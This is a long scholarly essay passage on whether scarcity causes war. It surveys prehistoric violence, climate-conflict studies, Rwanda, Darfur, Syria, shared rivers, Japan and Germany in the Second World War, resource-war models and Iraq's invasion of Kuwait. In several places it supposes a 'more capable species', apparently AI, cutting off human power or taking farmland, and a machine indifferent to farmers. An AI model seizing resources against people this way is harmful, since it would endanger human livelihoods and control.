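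The argument from scarcity usually starts with a permanent limit on energy and materials, which is closer to chronic shortage, and chronic shortage did not predict war. Upper and Lower, the villages that share a well, could plan for a dry month that comes every August by storing water or agreeing on shares. A drought that might come next year or in 20 years would be harder to plan for. Lower might promise to share its water when the drought came, but Upper could not be sure that Lower would keep the promise when Lower's own children were thirsty.

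The finding therefore supports a different version of premise 4, in which fear of losing a supply drives people to fight. Humans might have that fear if a more capable species could cut off their electricity or take their farmland without warning. Reliable guarantees would then do more to prevent conflict than a larger total supply. Ember and Ember similarly propose that assured disaster relief could reduce the risk of war among human societies.

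The rough ratings of written descriptions may contain errors, and societies that face disasters may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. Many of the descriptions also date from colonial times, after outsiders had brought new weapons, diseases and trade goods.

### How common early war was

In *War Before Civilization* (1996), the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley argued that his colleagues had made the past look too peaceful. He found that war was frequent among small societies and often killed a larger share of their people than it did in modern states. The psychologist Steven Pinker reached a wider audience with *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which listed 21 archaeological sites where violence caused an average of about 15% of deaths.

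The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that Pinker's list consisted of unusually violent places, including Jebel Sahaba. Selecting such places can greatly overstate the overall rate of violence. Suppose violence killed 40% of the people in ten cemeteries and 2% of those in 90 others of equal size. The overall rate would be 5.8%, but a list of the ten violent cemeteries and ten of the others would average 21%.

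Researchers who rely on bones can also undercount violence, because an arrow in the stomach may leave no mark on the skeleton. At Jebel Sahaba, almost half of the weapon parts were plain stone flakes that excavators would have overlooked anywhere else. The number of known victims there doubled only because researchers re-examined the remains with a microscope. Nobody knows whether the choice of sites or the missing wounds distorts the totals more.

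Living societies raise the same problem of selection. Of the societies in Ember and Ember's sample that were still free to fight, more than 70% fought at least once a year and fewer than 10% had little or no war. These figures seem to favour Keeley and Pinker, though the sample includes farmers and herders. Also, the largest political unit in about half of all the societies was a band or village, so a raid by one village on another counts as war even if only one person dies.

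In *Lethal aggression in mobile forager bands and implications for the origins of war* (2013), Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg used only the societies from the standard sample that they considered closest to early human life. They found 148 deadly incidents in 21 societies of mobile foragers. More than half involved a lone attacker, and most were accidents, executions within the group, or killings over personal quarrels or family disputes. One society, the Tiwi of Australia, accounted for almost half. Critics can reply that the foragers who survived long enough for anthropologists to visit mostly lived on land that stronger neighbours did not want, and that governments had already stopped some of them from fighting.

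The two sides disagree more about how old war is than about whether scarcity contributes to it. Pinker adopts Hobbes's three causes of quarrel, which are competition, fear and reputation. Keeley counted hard times, such as droughts, among the conditions that made war more likely. Ferguson thinks war became common only after people settled down, populations grew and there were concentrated resources worth seizing. He accepts that severe environmental change could make conflict worse. In Scientific American's *Prehistoric Carnage Site Is Evidence of Earliest Warfare*, he notes that the pottery found at Nataruk is usually associated with a more settled life and stored food, so a massacre there would fit his view.

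Fry would accept that settled groups fight over land and stored food, but he expects mobile bands to respond to shortage by moving on or visiting relatives elsewhere. Keeley and Pinker doubt that bands could move away so often, since the best hunting and fishing grounds were usually already occupied.

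## Drought, hunger and crowding as causes of war

Foragers can sometimes walk away from a shortage, but farmers depend on fields and wells they cannot move. If scarcity drives people to war, the effect should therefore be easy to see in settled societies. Many of these societies also left records of harvests, prices and battles, so researchers can test the idea with written evidence as well as skeletal injuries.

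### From Malthus to Homer-Dixon

The English economist Thomas Malthus gave the classic account of how population growth can lead to hunger and war in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He supposed that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food production can at best grow by an amount equal to its initial output in the same period. After a century there would be 16 times as many people and at most five times as much food. Population growth would have to stop long before then, either because people marry later and have fewer children or because hunger, disease and war kill more of them.

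War is only one of Malthus's checks, so a shortage could end in famine without any fighting. Malthus was wrong about the next two centuries, when the world's population grew about sixfold and food production grew faster. His reasoning fits older farming societies better, because their yields changed slowly. *1000 years of population, warfare, and climate change in pre-Columbian societies*, a study of the central Andes, adds climate to this reasoning. If a region's farmland feeds 20,000 people and a dry century cuts yields by a quarter, the land can feed only 15,000, and the region is overcrowded even though its population hasn't grown.

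In the 1990s, the Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon distinguished three sources of scarcity: shrinking supply, growing demand and unequal access. In the example of the two villages, the well might yield 80 buckets a day instead of 100, Upper's population might grow, or one rich family might keep half the water for its own fields. He thought the three sources often reinforce one another. When supply shrinks, powerful groups seize what is left, and the people they push out crowd onto poor land and wear it out. He expected this to cause unrest and rebellion inside poor countries more often than war between states.

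*The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict* (Koubi, 2025) reports a common objection that such theories treat people as unable to adapt, negotiate, trade or invent their way out of a shortage. Homer-Dixon's case studies also concentrated on places that had both scarcity and violence. Such cases can show how scarcity might lead to violence, but not how often people get through a shortage peacefully.

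### Wars in the cold centuries

The geographer David Zhang and colleagues looked for Malthus's mechanism in the period from 1400 to 1900, much of which was unusually cold. According to HKU Bulletin's *The Link Between War and the Weather* (2008), they studied more than 3,000 wars around the world and found that, over the long run, wars were more frequent in colder periods. They proposed that cold weather reduced harvests and raised food prices, which led to war, then famine, then a fall in population.

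This order of events fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than 500 independent years would provide, because temperatures stayed high or low for decades at a time. If the period contained six long warm or cold phases, and war was equally likely to rise or fall in each, war would have a 1 in 64 chance of fitting the expected pattern in all six by coincidence. Gunpowder, religious divisions and the growth of states also changed warfare during these centuries.

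Worldwide averages cannot show whether the regions with failed harvests were the ones that went to war, or whether hungry people started the fighting. Wars also raise food prices, because armies take grain and trample fields.

### Rainfall as a natural experiment

Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, but that could be because war makes countries poor. To find out whether hardship causes war, researchers need something that changes incomes and that war cannot affect. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) used rainfall in 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. Rainfall affected incomes there because farming was a large part of these economies, and farmers in the median country irrigated only 1% of the cropland.

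The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how rainfall affects the economy. When rainfall was 10% lower than the year before, economic growth was about half a percentage point lower.
2. Estimate how rainfall affects civil conflict. The same fall in rainfall raised the chance of conflict in the following year by about 1.2 percentage points.
3. Divide the second effect by the first. If rainfall affects conflict only through the economy, the result is the effect of growth on conflict:

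−0.122 / 0.049 ≈ −2.5

Each percentage point of lost growth raised the chance of conflict the next year by about 2.5 percentage points, so a loss of five points raised it by more than 12. This is a large effect, since these countries had a civil conflict in 27% of years.

Even if the estimate is right, it only partly supports the argument from scarcity. Miguel and colleagues suggest that armed groups find it easier to recruit young men who cannot earn a living. Those recruits may be fighting for pay, in a war about who governs the country. The data also include only conflicts that involved a government and in which at least 25 people died in battle in a year, so they leave out fights between herders over a waterhole, which are closer to what the argument describes.

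The result has not held up well. Ciccone (2011), in a comment also called *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, pointed out that rainfall can fall from one year to the next without a drought. If rainfall goes from 1,000 millimetres to 1,300 and back to 1,000, the third year counts as a fall of 23%, though it is a normal year. In the original data, conflict was more likely two years after high rainfall, but not significantly more likely after a dry year. When Ciccone extended the data to 2009, he found no robust link between rainfall and civil conflict.

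Miguel and Satyanath argued in *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict* that an earlier draft of this comment got its results from faulty computer code and outdated conflict data. But a finding that depends so heavily on how a dry year is defined is a weak basis for a general claim about hunger and war.

The third step of the method also has a problem, because rain can affect war in other ways, such as by turning roads to mud and stopping an army from moving. In *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, Mellon (2025) lists 194 possible side effects of this kind in studies that use weather as a natural experiment. He finds that side effects of a plausible size could often overturn the published results.

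### How much climate matters

Instead of relying on a single study, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, combined the 60 they considered most rigorous. They accepted only research that compared a place with itself at different times, usually with a model of this form:

conflict<sub>it</sub> = β × climate<sub>it</sub> + μ<sub>i</sub> + θ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

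Here i is a place and t is a period. The term μ<sub>i</sub> captures whatever makes one place generally more violent than another, so the difference in violence between Norway and Nigeria is never attributed to their weather. θ<sub>t</sub> captures changes that affect every place at once, and ε<sub>it</sub> is whatever remains unexplained. β, the coefficient of interest, is the effect of a change in climate.

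The researchers measured climate in standard deviations, which reflect how much the weather in a place normally varies. If temperatures follow a bell curve, about one year in six is at least one standard deviation hotter than average. In the median study, a change of this size towards heat or extreme rainfall raised violence between groups by 14% and violence between individuals by 4%. The average effect on group violence, with more weight given to precise studies, was 11%. All 27 modern estimates for temperature and related measures showed an increase in violence.

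These are relative increases. If a country has a 10% chance of conflict in a normal year, a 14% increase raises it to 11.4%.

Twenty-six researchers, including Koubi and Ciccone, disputed the result. Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues (2014), in *One effect to rule them all?*, made three objections:

- **Overlap.** Nineteen of the 22 modern studies of group conflict included African countries, often in the same years, so they were not independent evidence.
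- **Mixed outcomes.** The studies covered everything from non-violent land occupations to major civil wars, which may not respond to climate in the same way.
- **Selection.** Miguel and colleagues' paper from 2004 was the only published result on national rainfall and civil conflict. Several later papers that disagreed with it were missing.

When they repeated the analysis for civil conflict alone, using all the main climate measures in each study, the median effect fell to 3.5%, which they could not distinguish from zero. Hsiang's team replied, alleging five errors. In *Climate and conflict*, Buhaug and Nordkvelle (2014) accepted one minor coding mistake but stood by their objections.

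Research on the subject has more than doubled since then, and the new estimates are closer to the critics' figure. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) found a median effect of about 5% in 47 studies of group conflict. All three researchers who wrote the 2013 analysis also worked on this paper.

| Analysis | Type of conflict | Median effect of one standard deviation |
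|---|---|---|
| Hsiang and colleagues, 2013 | All violence between groups | 14% |
| Buhaug and colleagues, 2014 | Civil conflict only | 3.5%, possibly zero |
| Burke and colleagues, 2025 | All violence between groups | about 5% |

Heat itself seems to make people more aggressive, so some of this effect has nothing to do with scarcity. Koubi cites an analysis of 38,870 Major League Baseball games in which pitchers hit more batters on hot days. She finds no robust evidence that climate change directly causes groups to fight over scarce resources, and concludes that it influences group conflict mostly through economic hardship and migration.

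In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Mach, Kraan and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by questioning 11 experts separately for six to eight hours each, then bringing them together for two days. The panel included James Fearon, who developed the bargaining explanation of war. According to New Security Beat, it also included Burke and Buhaug, who had been among the fiercest opponents in the debate.

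The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They agreed that other causes mattered much more. The four they ranked highest were low economic and social development, weak states, inequality between groups, and a recent history of violence. Assuming that societies stayed as they were, the experts estimated on average a 13% chance that 2 °C of warming would substantially increase the risk of conflict, and a 26% chance that 4 °C would.

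### Farmland in Rwanda before 1994

*Land relations under unbearable stress* (1998), by the economists Catherine André and Jean-Philippe Platteau, describes a very crowded area in north-western Rwanda that they studied between 1988 and 1993. In those five years, the average farm shrank from about 0.36 hectares to 0.29, less than half a football pitch. Poor families sold plots in emergencies, often illegally, and the buyers tended to be households with wages from other work. By 1993, all the men in their early twenties still lived with their parents because they had no land to start a household on. Neighbours quarrelled over land, and so did fathers and sons.

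All three of Homer-Dixon's sources of scarcity were present in Rwanda before 1994, when extremists in the government and army organised the murder of at least 500,000 people, most of them members of the Tutsi minority. The area that André and Platteau studied was almost entirely Hutu, yet about 5% of its people died during the upheaval. The dead included Hutu who owned unusually large farms. André and Platteau conclude that some people used the chaos to settle old disputes and redistribute land.

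Land shortage therefore helps explain why Hutu killed Hutu neighbours, and perhaps why many poor young men joined militias. It explains the genocide itself much less well. Rwanda had been at war since 1990, when a mainly Tutsi rebel army invaded from Uganda, and Hutu extremists feared losing power. They used the army, local officials and radio broadcasts to direct the killing of Tutsi throughout the country, whether or not the victims had land worth taking.

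### Drought in Darfur and Syria

In the dry lands south of the Sahara, herders and farmers have often shared land, with farmers growing crops in the wet season and herders bringing their animals to graze after the harvest. When the rains fail elsewhere, herders may have to arrive while the crops are still in the field. A study cited by Koubi found that 1 °C of warming raised the likelihood of conflict by 54% where herders and farmers live side by side, compared with 17% elsewhere. This is some of the best evidence that shortage can make people fight over the scarce resource itself.

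Drought's role in the war in Darfur, in western Sudan, seems uncertain. Herders moved south onto farmland after droughts in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 2007 Ban Ki-moon, then the UN secretary-general, wrote that the conflict had begun as an ecological crisis. But in 2008 the economist Michael Kevane and the geographer Leslie Gray examined rainfall records and found that the main decline had come around 1971, with no downward trend in the three decades before the war began in 2003.

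A loss of rain 30 years earlier cannot explain the timing of the war. Rebels attacked government forces in 2003 because they believed the government had neglected and excluded their region. The government chose to respond by arming militias, largely from Arab herding groups. Old quarrels over land probably made those militias easier to recruit.

A severe drought struck Syria's farming north-east a few years before the uprising of 2011. Colin Kelley and colleagues argued in 2015 that climate change had made such a drought two to three times as likely, and that as many as 1.5 million people had left the countryside for crowded cities, where they added to the unrest.

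Jan Selby and colleagues disputed almost every step of this account in 2017. They found no good source for the figure of 1.5 million and thought that far fewer people had moved because of the drought. The government had also hurt farmers during the drought by cutting fuel and fertiliser subsidies. There was little evidence that migrants from the north-east had played an important part in the first protests. Those protests followed revolts in Tunisia and Egypt, and spread after police in the city of Daraa arrested and tortured boys for painting slogans against the regime.

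The drought caused great hardship and may have made some Syrians angrier with their government. But the war began when the government shot at protesters who were demanding political change rather than water.

### Why states rarely fight over rivers

If competition for a vital resource tended to cause war, shared rivers should be among the places where war is most likely, because nobody can live without water and countries upstream can take it before it reaches their neighbours.

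The geographer Aaron Wolf and colleagues collected reports of 1,831 dealings between states over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999. They classed 1,228 of them (67%) as cooperative, 507 (28%) as hostile and 96 (5%) as neutral. Only 37 disputes involved violence, and 30 of those were between Israel and its neighbours. None was a formal war over water. The last such war Wolf could find was between the Mesopotamian cities of Lagash and Umma, about 4,500 years ago.

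These totals are only a rough measure, because a friendly speech and a treaty that lasts for decades each count as one event. They also leave out violence within countries, where farmers and herders kill each other over water. But if scarcity alone were enough to cause wars between states, it would be hard to explain why there have been almost none.

The bargaining model may explain why such wars are rare. A downstream country gains little from winning a battle, because it would have to occupy upstream land indefinitely to control the flow. A war could cost far more than the water is worth. Growing a tonne of wheat takes roughly 1,000 tonnes of water, and a country can buy that wheat for a few hundred dollars. Egypt, which Koubi says gets 90% of its fresh water from the Nile, is one of the world's largest wheat importers.

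River water is also easy to divide. Both sides can measure the flow, and a state that breaks an agreement gains only a little water before the other notices. States can trade over a river as well, since a dam upstream can produce electricity for both countries and protect the one downstream from floods.

Peace does not guarantee that both sides get enough. The United States and Mexico have had a treaty on the Colorado River since 1944, but people use so much of its water that the river now seldom reaches the sea. A weak country may accept a poor share and keep the peace because fighting would leave it worse off.

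Wolf and colleagues found that disputes were most likely when a river basin changed faster than its institutions could adapt. This can happen when one country builds a large dam without an agreement, or when an empire breaks up and leaves a river running through several new states. In the Nile basin, for example, Ethiopia opened its Grand Renaissance Dam in 2025 without a binding agreement on how much water it would release in a drought. Egypt protested for years during construction but did not go to war to stop it.

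A country can also suspend a resource treaty to put pressure on an opponent in a conflict that has other causes. India and Pakistan signed a treaty on the Indus in 1960 and kept it through several wars. India suspended its part in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. The two countries fought the following month over the attack rather than the river.

### When shortage turns violent

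Sudden losses are more dangerous than low incomes that people expect. Ember and Ember likewise found that frequent war in small-scale societies went with fear of unpredictable disasters, not chronic shortage. Softening sudden losses should therefore reduce violence, and several studies have found that it does. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel report in *Climate change and conflict* that poor rainfall was much less likely to lead to violence in parts of Indonesia with irrigation. In India, guaranteeing paid work to rural people weakened the link between poor monsoons and a rebellion. In China, droughts led to fewer peasant revolts after farmers adopted the sweet potato, which survives dry weather.

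Institutions matter because they provide this help, settle disputes and enforce agreements. Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Will Wealth Weaken Weather Wars?*, found that hot weather raised the risk of conflict much less in African countries with higher national incomes. They think this is mainly because richer states are more capable. The 2004 study of rainfall found no significant difference between richer and poorer African countries, but the newer study covers more years and uses local data on weather and fighting.

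Conflict can destroy the institutions that would prevent more of it. *Climate Change, Conflict, and the Risk of Economic Collapse in Africa* (Ferguson, Burke and colleagues) describes a possible trap in which warming causes violence, violence slows economic growth, and poverty then leads to more violence.

Exclusion from power also makes shortages more dangerous, because people with no say in how a government shares out water or aid have less reason to accept its decisions. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel cite research finding that conflict in Africa was especially likely when a politically disadvantaged ethnic group received less rain than a more powerful neighbour. Droughts also caused less fighting between herders and farmers in countries where herders were better represented in the national government, which gave them another way to press their claims.

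## Wars between states for land and oil

States rarely fight over river water, perhaps because it is easy to divide and hard to capture. They are more likely to fight over farmland and oil, because a conqueror can keep them. In the Second World War, Japan attacked South-East Asia partly for its oil, and Germany attacked the Soviet Union partly for its farmland and oil. People who think scarcity leads states to war will probably cite these two cases first.

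### Japan and the embargo of 1941

In September 1931, Japanese army officers blew up a stretch of railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, blamed the Chinese and seized the region. Many officers had concluded from Germany's defeat in 1918 that a country dependent on imports could not win a long war, and Manchuria had coal, iron and farmland. The Depression strengthened their case, because the United States and the British Empire raised tariffs on the goods Japan needed to sell to pay for its imports.

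Japan still lacked oil after taking Manchuria. China found a giant oil field there in 1959, 14 years after the Japanese left. Japan imported about nine-tenths of its oil, most of it from the United States. When the fighting spread to the rest of China in 1937, Japan needed more fuel and became more dependent on the United States, which opposed the war. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended oil sales. Britain and the Dutch government in exile also cut off Japan's oil supplies.

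At the end of July, Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that Japan's oil stocks would last two years, or 18 months if it went to war. On those figures, if Japan waited six months, it would have enough left for only 13 or 14 months of war, and if it waited a year, enough for nine. Japan therefore had an incentive to start a preventive war. Its leaders knew that American industry was roughly ten times as large as theirs and that they would probably lose a long war, so they gambled on a short one.

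The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, produced more oil than Japan used. But the Philippines, then an American possession, lay beside the sea route from the Indies to Japan, and Japanese naval planners did not believe they could attack the Dutch without also fighting the United States. Japan opened the campaign in December 1941 by trying to cripple the American fleet at Pearl Harbor.

Japan could have had oil without a war, because the United States was willing to resume trade if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina. The political scientist Emily Meierding reports in a 2016 article for Good Authority that Japan's foreign minister, Togo Shigenori, called this condition "tantamount to telling us to commit suicide". In *Roundtable 13-4* (Karam, Ashford and colleagues, 2021), the historian Anand Toprani describes the attack on Pearl Harbor as a desperate attempt to keep what Japan had gained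 in China since 1931.

The shortage explains why Japan attacked when it did, but not the war in China, which came first and led to the embargo. Fear of a future shortage helped start that earlier war, as did nationalism and the army's ambition. Japan had set out to escape its dependence on imports, but fighting increased that dependence. It captured the Dutch oil fields within months, but American submarines sank so many tankers that by 1945 almost no oil was reaching Japan.

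### Hitler's case for conquering land

In *Mein Kampf* (1925), Adolf Hitler claimed that Germany's population was growing by nearly 900,000 a year and would outgrow its food supply. He rejected birth control because he thought it would weaken the nation, and he rejected better farming as a solution because he expected yields to reach a limit. Germany could export goods to pay for food, but its rivals could then starve it by blocking imports. Britain's blockade during the First World War had contributed to several hundred thousand German deaths. Hitler concluded that Germany had to take land in the east, mainly from Russia.

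Much of this was wrong. By the late 1920s, births exceeded deaths by only about half the number he gave, and by the late 1930s Germany grew more than four-fifths of its own food. The fear of a blockade was better founded, but Germany was likely to face one only if it went to war again. In November 1937 Hitler also told his commanders that Germany had to solve its problem of space by 1943 to 1945 at the latest, because other countries would by then have caught up in weapons.

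Germany could also trade with the Soviet Union, whose land Hitler wanted. Under agreements that began in 1939, the Soviet Union sent Germany about 1.5 million tonnes of grain and 900,000 tonnes of oil. Germany ended those deliveries by invading in June 1941.

Germany accompanied the invasion with a scheme that historians call the Hunger Plan. Herbert Backe, a senior official in the food ministry, proposed to feed the German army from Soviet farms and send the surplus to Germany. The occupiers would create this surplus by stopping food shipments from Ukraine and southern Russia to the cities and forest regions further north. Officials noted in May 1941 that tens of millions of people would starve. Germany never controlled the territory well enough to carry out the whole plan, but its army starved Leningrad, where up to a million civilians died. More than 3 million Soviet prisoners of war also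 died in German captivity, many of them from hunger.

Backe's calculation resembles that of the machine that covers a valley with solar panels because it places no value on the farmers there. But neither scarcity nor indifference can explain why Germany murdered about 6 million Jews, including skilled workers whose labour its war economy badly needed. Toprani likewise warns against reducing German strategy to a quest for resources, since that would leave out its racial ideology. Food was scarce once the war had begun, but the Nazis chose who would go hungry according to their ideology.

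Oil influenced how Germany fought more than why it fought. In 1941, Germany produced 5.7 million tonnes of oil, 4 million of it synthetic fuel made mostly from coal. It also relied heavily on Romanian wells, which could supply less than 6 million tonnes. In the summer of 1942, Hitler sent an army group towards the Soviet oil fields in the Caucasus. Meierding quotes him as saying, "Unless we get the Baku oil, the war is lost." German troops never reached Baku. They held the small field at Maikop for about five months, but the Red Army had wrecked most of the field's equipment before leaving.

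### Prosperity with less land

West Germany and Japan both grew rich after losing the Second World War. West Germany had about half of Germany's 1937 territory, and it took in some 8 million refugees and expelled Germans by 1950. Its economy roughly doubled in the following decade. Japan lost Korea, Taiwan and Manchuria and still had to import nearly all its oil. By the end of the 1960s, it had the second-largest market economy in the world.

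This is good evidence that neither country needed an empire to feed its people or fuel its factories, but weaker evidence that their earlier fears were foolish, because conditions had changed. In the 1930s, many governments were closing their markets, and no country could be sure of buying what it needed in a crisis. After 1945, the United States opened its markets to both countries, and its navy protected the sea routes that Japan depended on.

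### Copeland on the fear of losing trade

The political scientist Dale Copeland builds a theory on that difference in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Liberals often argue that trade makes war less likely, while realists reply that a country that depends on imports has a reason to seize the source. Copeland thinks each can be right, depending on what leaders expect. A country that depends on trade has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects that trade to continue, but it may attack before it grows weaker if it expects others to cut it off.

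Suppose a country gains B if trade continues and loses C if others cut it off, and believes there is a probability q that trade will continue. The value it expects from peace is:

qB − (1 − q)C

Suppose also that a war would be worth −10 to it, because even a victory would do more harm than good.

| | B | C | Value of peace if q is 90% | Value of peace if q is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends heavily on trade | 10 | 30 | 6 | −18 |
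| Depends little on trade | 2 | 6 | 1.2 | −3.6 |

A country does better by fighting only if it depends heavily on trade and is pessimistic about future trade. The same country stays at peace when it is optimistic, so the current amount of trade does not by itself determine whether it fights.

Copeland's theory fits Japan in 1941 well, although other countries stopped trading with Japan mainly because of its conquests. The theory fits Germany less well because Hitler's pessimism about trade came from a belief that races must struggle for land, and his government turned away from world markets partly to prepare for war. Leaders who expect to lose trade can cause that loss through their own policies.

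### A model of growing scarcity

As a resource runs out, the incentive to seize it could grow or shrink, because there is less to take but each unit is worth more. In *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars*, Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues (2011) work out when each effect is stronger. In their model, one country owns a resource such as oil and another has to import it. In each period, the importer can either keep buying or arm and invade. An invasion gives it a share of what is left in the ground and destroys the rest, and the share is larger if the importer has more arms.

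Whether scarcity raises an importer's bill depends on the elasticity of demand, σ, the percentage by which buyers cut their use when the price rises by 1%. If σ is 0.5, halving the supply quadruples the price, so the bill doubles. If σ is 2, the price rises by only about 41%, and the bill falls.

Suppose the importer could capture the whole resource. Its gain from war would be all its future import bills, which it would no longer have to pay, minus the cost of arming, l:

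(1 − β<sup>σ</sup>)<sup>−1/σ</sup> × e<sup>1 − 1/σ</sup> − l

Here e is the amount of the resource left and β is the weight that the importer gives to the next period compared with the present one. The table shows how the total of future bills changes as the resource runs out, with the starting value set at 1:

| Share of the resource left | Future bills if σ is 0.5 | Future bills if σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
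| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.32 |

If arming costs 3 on this scale and the price elasticity of demand (σ) is 0.5, the importer gains from war once less than a third of the resource is left, but if σ is 2, it never gains. For oil, Acemoglu and colleagues cite short-run estimates of σ between 0.01 and 0.1, and a higher long-run figure that is still below 1. By this reasoning, growing scarcity would make a war for oil more tempting.

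Competition between oil companies can bring war sooner. A company that expects an invasion next year has a reason to sell all its oil this year. When every company does this, the oil runs down faster, which gives the importer a reason to invade earlier. If nothing limits how fast the companies can pump, war breaks out immediately, however ruinous it is for the exporter. A government that controls sales can sometimes prevent this by slowing extraction. But government control may also provoke a war, because the importer then has to stay armed to get good terms and may prefer one invasion to arming indefinitely.

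Acemoglu and colleagues apply the model to the War of the Pacific (1879–1884), in which Chile fought Bolivia and Peru. The border in the Atacama desert had mattered little until the region's guano and nitrates became valuable. Both were used as fertiliser, and nitrates were also used in explosives. Chile and Bolivia agreed in 1866 to share the proceeds from guano, but attempts to manage the industry jointly failed. Chile won the deposits, and its government's revenue rose from 15 million pesos in 1880 to 60 million in 1890. Chile's war is a much clearer case of a profitable war for resources than Japan's or Germany's.

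The model leaves out the possibility that people will find substitutes, as they did for Chile's nitrates. German chemists learned to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, and their first factory opened in 1913. Chile's industry declined steeply after the First World War. Demand that hardly responds to price for a few years can become much more responsive once scarcity leads people to look for substitutes.

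The model also gives a reason for peace. With the demand curve used in the table, war can benefit the importer only if it captures more than this share of the resource, even when arming costs nothing:

σ<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

The share is 50% if σ is 0.5 and about 77% if σ is 0.1. A country that can hardly manage with less oil also suffers badly if war destroys some of it. So the temptation to seize a vital resource depends on being able to take it nearly intact.

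### Oil near borders and oil in the treasury

Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *The geography of interstate resource wars*, tested whether ease of capture affects conflict by measuring how far oil fields lie from the borders between pairs of countries. They expected conflict to be most likely when only one country has oil near the border, where its neighbour can easily reach it. If both have oil there, each risks losing its own by starting a fight.

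Records of conflicts since the Second World War support the theory that the location of oil affects the risk of conflict between states. When only one country in a pair had oil, and the oil lay very near the border, conflict was more than three times as likely as when neither had any. When the oil was far from the border, the likelihood was not clearly different. This pattern is better evidence for the theory than a simple link between oil and war, because the theory predicts that location matters. But it doesn't show what any particular government wanted.

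Contrary to the argument from scarcity, having plenty of oil can also lead a state into war, because it makes the government rich. In *Petro-Aggression* (2013), the political scientist Jeff Colgan found that countries that earn a large share of their income from oil exports get into more military disputes than others, especially when their leaders came to power through a revolution. Such leaders are often willing to take risks, and oil money pays for weapons and for the political support they need to stay in power after a failed war. One of Colgan's examples is Libya under Muammar Gaddafi, which invaded Chad.

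### Why conquering oil rarely pays

Meierding makes the fullest case against the idea that states fight for oil in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020). She examined more than 600 military disputes between states from 1912 to 2010, about 180 of which took place in territory with oil. According to the roundtable by Karam and colleagues, more than 85% of those 180 had little to do with it. In the book's conclusion, *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, Meierding sorts the rest into three kinds:

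- **Oil spats** are minor clashes over oil that end before they become wars. There were fewer than 20.
- **Oil campaigns** are attacks on oil fields during a war that began for other reasons, such as Germany's advance into the Caucasus and Japan's invasion of the Dutch East Indies.
- **An oil gambit** is an attempt by a desperate government to save itself by seizing a neighbour's oil. The only example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

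Emily Meierding found no war that a state had started mainly to get more oil. She attributes this to four obstacles that a conqueror faces: fighting damages wells and pipelines, local people resist and can sabotage what remains, other countries respond with sanctions or force, and the foreign companies that provide money and expertise are reluctant to invest in conquered fields. Buying oil is usually much easier, and countries kept buying it whether a barrel cost less than $10 or more than $145. The United States considered seizing oil fields in the Middle East in 1975, after an Arab embargo had driven up prices, but decided against it.

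These obstacles were lower in earlier centuries, when European states conquered territory for gold, spices, salt and iron. Meierding suggests that by the time oil became valuable, nationalism had made foreign rule harder and other states had become less tolerant of conquest. Some of the obstacles might also be low for a more capable species, which would not need human investors or engineers and could probably stop saboteurs. It would still have a reason to avoid damaging equipment it wanted to use.

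Several reviewers think Meierding goes too far. Colgan agrees that people exaggerate how willing states are to fight for oil, but points out that oil can be one of several causes of a war. Japan's attack in 1941 brought the United States and the Dutch East Indies into the war, so calling it a campaign within an existing conflict understates oil's role. Emma Ashford, another contributor to the roundtable, objects that Meierding's categories exclude many difficult cases by definition. A reviewer for H-Diplo/ISSF adds that Meierding does not quantify the costs of conquest, so nobody can tell whether a particular war for oil would have been profitable.

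The political scientist Rosemary Kelanic explains why governments may still want to control oil directly. In peacetime, a country that loses one supplier can usually buy from another at a higher price. During a war, an enemy can cut off supplies altogether, and an army cannot fight without fuel. The war itself then makes oil scarce, as it did for Germany and Japan. Her argument is compatible with the modest version of Meierding's, that oil rarely starts wars but can greatly widen them.

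### Iraq's invasion of Kuwait

Iraq ended its eight-year war with Iran in 1988 with debts of about $80 billion. Chardell (2023) reports in *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* that Iraq's oil revenue in 1989 was $13.3 billion, about half its prewar level. In the spring of 1990, Kuwait was pumping about 2 million barrels a day, above its OPEC quota of 1.5 million, which helped keep prices low. Kuwait had also refused to forgive $8 billion of Iraqi debt or provide another $10 billion.

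Iraq had plenty of oil but was short of money, and it wanted less oil on the market so that its own would sell for more. Its case therefore does not fit the usual story of a country seizing a resource it lacks.

The two countries could have settled the dispute by cutting production, but Iraq had reason to doubt Kuwait's word. In June, the emir said Kuwait would keep to its quota, but his foreign minister then contradicted him. In July, Kuwait's oil minister made the same promise, but said days later that from October Kuwait would pump as much as it liked. By then, Iraq was already moving towards war.

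Drawing mainly on Iraqi records that American forces captured in 2003, Chardell argues that money was not Saddam Hussein's main motive. Saddam thought the Soviet Union's decline would leave the United States unchecked for about five years. He expected the United States and Israel to use that time to weaken or overthrow him, and concluded that Kuwait was helping them by driving down the price of oil. "The battle is broader than Kuwait," he told a visitor that autumn. Iraq had prepared one plan to take two islands and a strip of land near the border, and another to take the whole country. Saddam chose the larger plan in late July because he thought it would do more to deter his enemies.

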